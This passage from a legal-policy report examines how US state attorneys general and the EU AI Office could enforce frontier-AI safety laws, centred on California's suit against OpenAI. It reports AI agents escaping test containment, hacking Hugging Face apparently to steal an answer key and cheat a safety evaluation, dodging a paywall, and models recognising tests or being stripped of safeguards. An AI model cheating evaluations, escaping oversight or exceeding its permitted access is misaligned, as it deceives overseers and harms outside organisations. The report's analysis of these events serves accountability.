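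A wide margin would sometimes impose costly safeguards on a model that didn't need them. Developers in the American states could also easily undermine it, because they choose their own thresholds. A company with a 15-point margin could cancel it out by raising its threshold from 50 to 65, although it would have to publish and justify the change.

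## How state attorneys general investigate and sue

Test logs and retests lead to a penalty only if someone sues the developer for one. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General, currently Rob Bonta, can bring that suit. The act's enforcement clause, section 22757.15 (reproduced by Public.Law), penalises large frontier developers for four violations: not filing a compliant document, making a forbidden false or misleading statement, not reporting a critical safety incident, and not following their own framework.

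The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The clause provides no other remedy, so it gives the Attorney General no express power to make a developer repeat a test, keep a snapshot or stop using a model. To get such orders, California has to use older, broader laws, which Bonta cited when he sued OpenAI in November 2026.

### From a tip to a judgment in California

A case could begin with a call to the Attorney General's hotline from the engineer who saw scores of 4 and 26 on the practice servers. It could also begin with a complaint from a watchdog like the Midas Project, which has complained about OpenAI, or from a victim such as Hugging Face.

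The evidence may disappear quickly, because SB 53 doesn't require the developer to keep the snapshot or the transcripts. The office can send a preservation demand, a letter listing what the company must not delete. Here it would list the March snapshot, every run of the test and the team's messages about it. A California company has to preserve evidence once a lawsuit is probable, and after receiving the letter, it would find it hard to claim that it didn't expect one. If staff delete the files anyway, a judge can infer that the contents would have hurt the company. The company also learns from the letter what interests the state, so an office working from a secret tip may prefer to send it together with a subpoena.

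An investigative subpoena orders a company to hand over documents or to send people to answer questions under oath. California's Government Code lets the Attorney General issue one before filing a lawsuit and without a judge's permission. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that such a subpoena is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A demand for every run of the cyber test on one snapshot in March, including abandoned runs, should easily meet that standard.

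The company's lawyers will usually negotiate over the scope and deliver files in batches. If they refuse or stall, the Attorney General can't punish the company directly and must ask a court to order it to comply. Disobeying the court's order is contempt, but the company can appeal the order first, which may take months.

When the office has enough evidence, it files a complaint alleging what happened and which laws the company broke. The company can ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, break no law. If the judge refuses, the case moves to discovery, in which each side can require the other to produce documents and can question its witnesses under oath. California's rules also let a party inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's electronic information. The legislature was probably thinking of databases, but the state has a good argument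 that this rule lets it run the March snapshot again, on the company's own hardware, with ten attempts per server.

A judge decides unfair competition cases without a jury, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020). This should help the state in a dispute about elicitation, since it has to explain the subject only to the judge.

A contested case can take years. California sued Johnson & Johnson in May 2016 for playing down the risks of its pelvic mesh implants and won in January 2020, but the company's last appeal didn't fail until February 2023. If a case over an AI model tested in 2026 took that long, the developer would probably have withdrawn the model long before the judgment. A state can ask the court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. California sued Uber and Lyft in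 May 2020 for treating drivers as contractors and got a preliminary injunction that August, but in November the companies persuaded voters to exempt them from the law.

Many cases end in a settlement that a judge approves. A settlement with an AI developer could oblige it to keep snapshots, register tests in advance or accept an outside monitor, none of which SB 53 requires. But companies usually settle without admitting anything, so the public might never learn whether the score of 26 was genuine or caused by a faulty server.

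### People v. OpenAI

Two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to the company. In the letter, dated 4 August and published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026), they described the intrusion as an attempt to steal an answer key and cheat on a safety evaluation. According to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition thought OpenAI might have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. Such a letter doesn't compel a company to do anything, but it warns that lawsuits may follow, and it can help smaller states share the work of an investigation.

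California announced its own investigation in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico, notes that Bonta already had some legal leverage over the company through a binding agreement he signed with it when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement requires, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta could presumably enforce it separately, an option he probably lacks against other developers.

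California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and announced it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, the office sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and continued the experiments despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

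Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The total doesn't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. Some may have resembled the Hugging Face intrusion, while others may have involved an agent that only opened a web page it wasn't supposed to reach.

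The state says it can't find out because OpenAI has withheld the details. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". The rest, according to the state, was self-serving blog posts and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports that the state also alleges OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

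OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

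Anthropic's disclosures of similar incidents support OpenAI's claim that the problem is not unique to it. This helps OpenAI more on the question of how carefully a developer should contain its models than on the charge that it misled people about its own controls. The published reports weaken the accusation of secrecy about Hugging Face, but the outside reviewers examined only one week of events, and the state wants to know about dozens of other incidents.

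### What the older laws offer

The complaint's title cites California's unfair competition law and the public nuisance provisions of its Civil Code, but not SB 53's penalty clause. Its opening pages don't mention SB 53, and neither do the reports by Xinhua, Boone and Johnson.

The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under the unfair competition law, without citing SB 53 in the title. The unfair competition law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and Californian courts let plaintiffs use a breach of almost any other law as the "unlawful" practice.

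| | SB 53 penalty clause | Unfair competition law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General, local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | Attorney General, local prosecutors, and people who suffered special harm |
| What the plaintiff must prove | One of the four violations | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares |
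| Good-faith exception | Yes, for false statements that were also reasonable | No general exception | No, but what the company knew can matter |
| What a court can order | A civil penalty | Changes in conduct and repayment; in public cases, also penalties | An end to the nuisance, sometimes including payment for the clean-up |
| Time limit for suing | Probably one year | Four years | Usually none while the nuisance continues |

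SB 53 would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face incident. The intrusion may not count as a critical safety incident, and the research prototype may have used too little computing power to count as a frontier model. If Bonta accused OpenAI of breaking one of its two frameworks, the company could dispute which one the law made binding. The state can avoid these arguments by suing under the unfair competition law and showing that OpenAI's public statements were likely to deceive people.

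The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The company might object that the legislature deliberately protected honest and reasonable statements in SB 53, and that the state shouldn't use another law to get around that protection. This objection looks fairly weak. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use the unfair competition law against conduct that another law clearly permits, but SB 53 only exempts such statements from its own ban.

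The time limits could matter even more for falsified tests. SB 53 sets no deadline for suing, so California's general one-year limit on penalties owed to the state probably applies. Volkswagen, Ranbaxy, Industrial Bio-Test and Daihatsu all cheated for years before they were exposed. Even a four-year limit would have barred suits over their earliest cheating, unless a court counted the time from the date of discovery.

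The older law may also apply to weak testing that SB 53 allows. If a developer promised only "appropriate testing", gave its model one attempt per server and honestly reported that it succeeded on 4 of 40, the state could call the practice "unfair" because it exposed the public to a danger the developer could have discovered with little effort. California courts disagree about how to define unfairness, and some weigh the harm a practice causes against the reasons for it. The state would need a convincing retest and evidence of how other developers tested their models, and it might still lose.

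Public nuisance is a less certain basis for the OpenAI suit. Ten Californian cities and counties used it against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing it was dangerous, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 a Californian judge rejected nuisance claims against opioid manufacturers. A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the known victims of OpenAI's agents are mostly individual organisations. The state argues that a future incident could put almost any internet-connected product or service at risk, but a judge might find this too speculative.

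Other states have also relied on general laws. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims. Boone counts at least eight states that were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT before California filed. Those cases are about harm to users, but they give state lawyers experience in getting records from the company.

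### The advocacy groups' lawsuit

In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026.

In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups ask only for an injunction. They rely on the developers' own warnings, arguing that the companies have said AI could cause a catastrophe, yet don't fully understand their models and have no reliable way to control them. The groups also cite the Hugging Face intrusion, the false tip to the Philadelphia police and an Anthropic model that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

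The groups first have to show that they may sue. Since 2004, the unfair competition law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they object to. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverts staff time to counter a threat to its mission, provided the time wasn't spent on the lawsuit. An advocacy group that helped people deal with AI incidents might qualify, but campaigning about AI that it would have done anyway probably wouldn't be enough.

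SB 53 doesn't clearly bar the groups from suing. Only the Attorney General can sue for its civil penalty, but the groups aren't asking for a penalty. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private group use the unfair competition law to sue a store that allegedly sold cigarettes to minors, although the criminal law the group relied on gave private parties no right to sue. The developers can reply that the legislature deliberately made the Attorney General the only enforcer of SB 53 so that private groups couldn't sue them over every sentence in a framework.

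The remedy may be the harder problem. Judges sometimes refuse to issue an injunction that would make them supervise a complex industry, and they may see AI development as a matter for the legislature. An order to follow a published framework or keep test records would be easier to justify than an order to stop building more capable models. Reaching discovery would help the groups even if they lost, because they could demand test records from five developers at once.

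### New York and Illinois

From January 2027, New York will divide oversight of AI developers between two agencies. The new office in the Department of Financial Services will collect developers' reports, but it can penalise them only for missing or false ownership statements. The state's Attorney General will have to sue to penalise a developer for breaking its framework, issuing a misleading summary or failing to report an incident.

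If the score in a developer's system card were much higher than the one in its earlier confidential summary, the office's staff would be better placed than the Attorney General to notice and ask about it. But they would need the Attorney General's lawyers, who might have other priorities, to take the case to court. The arrangement should work well if the two agencies share documents and staff early, before the developer has deleted anything.

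New York's Attorney General can also sue under a general law, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality by businesses and doesn't require proof of intent to deceive. Courts can order the business to change its conduct and repay money. As in California, the Attorney General can issue subpoenas before suing.

Illinois divides the work similarly between its Attorney General and its emergency agency. Developers must report incidents to both, so the Attorney General won't have to wait for the agency to forward a report. Once annual audits begin in 2028, an Illinois case could also start from a specific audit finding, whereas a California case may depend on a tip. The Illinois Attorney General can also investigate deceptive statements under the state's Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act.

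### Trade secrets and legal privilege

A developer will probably object that its transcripts, prompts and test tasks are trade secrets. They often are, but California's trade-secret privilege doesn't apply if secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice. A judge can also limit access to named lawyers and experts. Even before a lawsuit, the Government Code makes it a crime for an official to improperly disclose confidential business information obtained by subpoena. But the state can keep this material secret only if its computers are secure, so a developer could reasonably insist that experts examine the weights and the most dangerous transcripts on the developer's premises.

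Communications with lawyers have stronger protection. After an incident, a company often has its lawyers direct the internal investigation, partly to keep the findings confidential. But this doesn't make the underlying facts secret. The log of the run that scored 26 is an ordinary business record even if someone later sent it to a lawyer, while the lawyer's advice on whether to publish the score is privileged.

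A company may have to hand over a report by outside experts even if a law firm commissioned it. After Capital One's data breach in 2019, a law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and the bank tried to withhold Mandiant's report. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. A state could make the same argument about a developer's technical review of an escaped agent.

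### Whether disclosure laws violate free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. According to PPC Land, xAI argued that another California law, AB 2013, compels speech by making developers publish information about their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", Bloomberg Government reports in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado's attorney general over that state's AI Act, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*.

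The California case had reached an appeals court by summer. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, CAIDP expected a decision later in 2026. The Open Markets Institute joined a brief defending the law and argued that basic disclosures help identify copyright problems, bias and market concentration.

xAI's trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The free-speech argument is more serious. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of two state disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* it objected to making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* it objected to making online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. A developer could compare these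 duties with SB 53's requirement to assess catastrophic risk.

California can answer that those laws drew companies into controversies about lawful speech, while a dangerous-capability assessment concerns what a product can do. The Supreme Court has long allowed states to require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their own services. Whether a model broke into 4 servers or 26 is such a fact, but whether the result makes a catastrophe likely is partly opinion. The duty to publish test results therefore looks easier to defend than the duty to publish judgments about risk. The ban on misleading statements should be easier still to defend, at least for statements meant to win customers, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

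### Limited technical staff

The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. The company can afford far more, and its engineers know how the tests worked. But a state office can hire outside experts or share them with other states, and it can question the developer's engineers under oath during discovery. OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face intrusion also included much of the technical reconstruction that the state would otherwise have had to do.

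A small office will still tend to choose cases that need less expertise. A judge can compare a promise of constant oversight with several days of undetected hacking without knowing how OpenAI scored its tests. But the judge would have to follow experts arguing over tools, token limits and thresholds to decide whether one attempt per server was enough. States may therefore focus on escaped agents and broken promises, and leave weak tests unchallenged when they cause no visible harm.

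### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. According to his office, California Attorney General Bonta repeatedly urged Congress to remove the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it in July.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. It could argue, for example, that one state is regulating companies across the country. California has a good reply in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld the state's rules on how farmers keep pigs whose pork is sold there, even though most of that pork came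 from other states. Most of the leading American AI developers also have their headquarters in California, so the state can more easily show an interest in their conduct.

A comprehensive federal AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The effect of such a law on state enforcement would depend on its wording. A clause aimed at state rules for frontier models could end penalties under SB 53 but leave the unfair competition law intact, because that law applies to every kind of business. The 2025 proposal exempted some general laws of this kind. A broader clause could block enforcement of both SB 53 and the unfair competition law, and OpenAI might then ask the court to dismiss at least part of California's case.

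Developers argue that a single national standard would spare them from following several slightly different laws. That is a reasonable aim, but Congress could set such a standard and still let states enforce it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, for instance, sets federal rules and lets state attorneys general sue companies that break them.

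## EU enforcement against foreign and open-weight providers

The European Commission can investigate a company, decide that it broke the AI Act and fine it without going to court first. A company that disputes the decision must ask the EU's courts to overturn it. In California, by contrast, the Attorney General has to win in court or settle before a developer pays anything. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. They are harder to use against a company with no money or staff in Europe, or against a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

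The European Commission's AI Act help site describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue isn't enough. In March 2026, before those powers took effect, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, according to Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026).

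### From an information request to a fine

| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it can demand | Main protection for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | To check compliance | Documents the Act requires, and any other information needed to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code | The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states |
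| Measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | Compliance with certain duties, safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Normally at least ten working days to respond |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach, including a false answer or refused access | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings, a written reply and full review by the EU's Court of Justice |

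The Commission doesn't have to take every step. It can fine a provider for a misleading answer without ever evaluating the model.

A case can start with the AI Office's own monitoring or with a complaint from a downstream provider, a company that builds products on someone else's model. It can also start with the Scientific Panel, 60 outside experts described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue a formal alert about a model, and a third of its members can authorise a request for information.

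The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request a model's weights, the servers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

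Without the rule on logging, a developer could watch the requests during an outside test and might recognise it as a test. With logging off, the AI Office could give the March snapshot ten attempts at each of the 40 practice servers, and the provider could see little more than that its processors were busy. The model might still detect the test, and the Commission can't load a snapshot that the provider has deleted.

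The Commission can hire outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, which could be awkward because the field is small. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the Scientific Panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for several developers before release.

**Measures.** Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and representatives, but the clause omits Article 55, which contains the testing duty. The Commission therefore has no clear power to order a provider to repeat a weak test, such as one that gave the model a single attempt per server. It could run its own evaluation and order safeguards if the results raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It could also fine the provider for breaching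 Article 55. A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

Withdrawal and recall are the strongest measures. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned both measures when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

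The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. The AI Act itself doesn't mention such interim measures for general-purpose models, so a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature hadn't granted.

Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It can then see the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can read almost the whole file unredacted, but the provider's own employees can't.

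The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, while the limit for penalties under SB 53 is probably one year. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If a provider falsified a test in March 2027, and the Commission first asked about it in 2031, the Commission would have until 2036 to impose a fine.

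### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests in the week of 24 August 2026. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Her statement fits the date of 24 August given by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, and rules out two other reported dates, 29 August and 1 September. The Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

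More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, generally because they hadn't published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security, and the Commission hasn't published how many.

Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. None of these topics directly concerns how hard staff tried to elicit a dangerous capability. But Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their Article 55 duties, which include testing.

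The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The AI Act doesn't distinguish between simple and binding requests. Article 91 requires a provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. But Euractiv reports that if a company didn't answer, the Commission would send a new request, and the company would risk a fine only if it ignored that one too.

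A request can therefore compel a provider to hand over any logs and transcripts it has kept and to state how many attempts its staff made. It can't compel staff to testify under oath, as a Californian subpoena can, or let officials search an office. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, that the Commission can demand facts but can't force a company to admit an infringement, and the same limit probably applies to these requests.

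OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the first recipients. The early requests went mainly to companies that weren't already talking informally with the AI Office, according to Cornelißen. By 12 October, Virkkunen had confirmed that the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026)).

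The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which the panel contributed. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

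Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such research. As in California, the first big case is likely to be about escaped agents. A ruling that the Act doesn't cover internal tests would also make it harder to challenge a weak test of an unreleased model.

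### Who would do the testing

In July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36. In June, Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The figures of 36 and over 40 probably describe the same unit, counted differently.

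Either number is small for the amount of work. If a thorough evaluation occupied six people for three months, 36 people could do 24 a year, but they would have no time to read replies to information requests, handle incident reports or prepare fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November, the group and others urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results, which the AI Office largely has to take on trust.

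The office has help from outside experts and from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Cornelißen.

### Providers with no European office

EU regulators can easily enforce rules against most leading American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have Irish subsidiaries and paying customers across the EU. Enforcement is harder against a company with no office, assets or staff in Europe.

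Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before offering a model there. This is meant to give the AI Office a point of contact. The representative keeps the documentation, answers the AI Office's requests, and must verify that the provider has met its duties, including any testing duties under Article 55. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

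A representative's resignation letter could alert the Commission to a violation. But the provider chooses and pays its representative, much as factories in Gujarat hired their own auditors, and a representative who sees only the documents couldn't tell if the provider's staff had left out a second test run. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines against providers, not their representatives, so the Commission can't collect from the representative if the provider refuses to pay.

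A provider that appoints no authorised representative breaches Article 54 and can be fined for that alone. The Commission can order it to appoint one and, if it refuses, restrict or withdraw the model. Courts in the member states will enforce the fine against any of the provider's property within their reach, perhaps including money that European customers owe it. American courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce the fine.

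Clearview AI, an American company, is not known to have paid any of the €95.7 million in fines that European data protection authorities imposed on it between 2022 and 2024. It had collected billions of photographs from the internet, including pictures of Europeans, to build a facial recognition service for the police. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Italian and Greek authorities also ordered it to appoint a representative in the EU. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company hadn't complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview argued that it had no office or customers in the EU and that EU law didn't apply.

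The Dutch authority responded by investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, which might at least make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe. The AI Act contains no fines for the managers of a model provider. A fine under the Act expires after five years if nobody tries to collect it, but each attempt restarts the five-year period.

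### What happened to DeepSeek

A company that wants European users is easier to influence than Clearview, which had little to lose in Europe. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a popular chatbot, what personal data they collected. The companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

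By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, which stopped new downloads, but people who had already installed it could keep using it. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The companies had to consider the report but didn't have to agree with it.

DeepSeek later cooperated with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which was investigating whether the company warned users clearly enough about false answers. DeepSeek offered changes, and the authority made them binding and closed the case. This suggests that a company may deny that European law applies to it and still cooperate when it wants to stay in the market.

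The Italian order covered the DeepSeek chatbot's use of personal data, so it didn't apply to copies of the R1 model on other companies' servers. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, and Microsoft and Amazon began offering the model to cloud customers in the same week as the order.

An order to withdraw a model under the AI Act would be more targeted. But Article 93 is directed at providers, so the Commission may not be able to use it to make a cloud host or an app store remove the model. Large hosts would probably remove it anyway, because they have offices, customers and other dealings with regulators in Europe.

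European companies that build on the model are under pressure too. If a developer has clearly barred others from distributing or using its model in the EU, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there as the model's provider. That company would inherit the duty to test for systemic risks, which few businesses could fulfil for a model they didn't train. Most would probably choose a different model.

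### Models that anyone can download

If a provider releases a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, it doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office, supply documentation to downstream companies, or appoint an authorised representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

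None of the three exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. Some well-known open-weight models don't qualify even without systemic risk, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use or require large companies to ask permission. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to make a separate agreement with Meta.

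A capable model can fall below the systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the basis for R1, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, including after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The provider would then lose the exemptions.

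An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Meta released its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. A withdrawal order could still remove the official download page, end the provider's own paid service, and lead cloud hosts to drop the model. Ordinary businesses would probably stop using it, but a criminal who had saved the weights could keep using them without future updates.

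The AI Office can therefore achieve far more before an open-weight release than after it. Because of the notification duty, the office may know about the model months in advance. An interim measure delaying publication by a month could matter more than a large fine a year later, if the Commission could establish that the Act already applied.

**Who is responsible after a modification.** Anyone can train a downloaded model further. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who does so becomes the provider of a new model only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations.

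Removing a model's safeguards takes far less. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Someone who did this to a newer model wouldn't become its provider, though hacking with it would still be a crime. The original provider would remain responsible for the original model, so it should test what the model can do after cheap modifications. OpenAI did so before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, by training the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The AI Office could cite this as evidence that such tests were feasible by then.

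Anyone with enough computing power can check a developer's claims about an open-weight model. A model with 400 billion parameters fits on a single server with eight large GPUs. Ten attempts at each of the 40 practice servers would cost about $4,000, based on the roughly $10 per run that Britain's AI Security Institute paid for its hacking tests. The tester can remove the safeguards and train the model further, and the developer can't see the test or withdraw the copy being tested.

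The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has already tested DeepSeek's models in this way. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and published its results in September 2025. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the study.

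The AI Office could do the same without using Article 92. If the model broke 26 servers and the developer had reported 4, the office could then use Article 91 to ask how many attempts the developer's staff had made and whether they had tested the same snapshot, since it couldn't learn either from the public weights.

### Signatories of the code and those that refused

Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the full code when it opened for signature in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

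EUbusiness reported that the AI Office promised to work closely with providers, particularly signatories, in the first year. The office's guidelines say that for signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the code. If a signatory tests its model with only one attempt at each practice server and no tools, the office can point to the commitments to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what attackers could do, then show that the test fell short. It doesn't first have to persuade a court that these standards are reasonable, because the company accepted them.

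However, the Commission can fine a signatory only for breaking the Act, not for breaking the code alone, so it would still have to establish that the weak test breached Article 55. The signatory could argue that it met the legal duty in some other way. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine, which would probably help a company that had followed most of them.

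xAI is in the same position as a full signatory for dangerous-capability tests, since these fall under the chapter it signed. It has to find its own way of showing that it complies with the duties on transparency and copyright.

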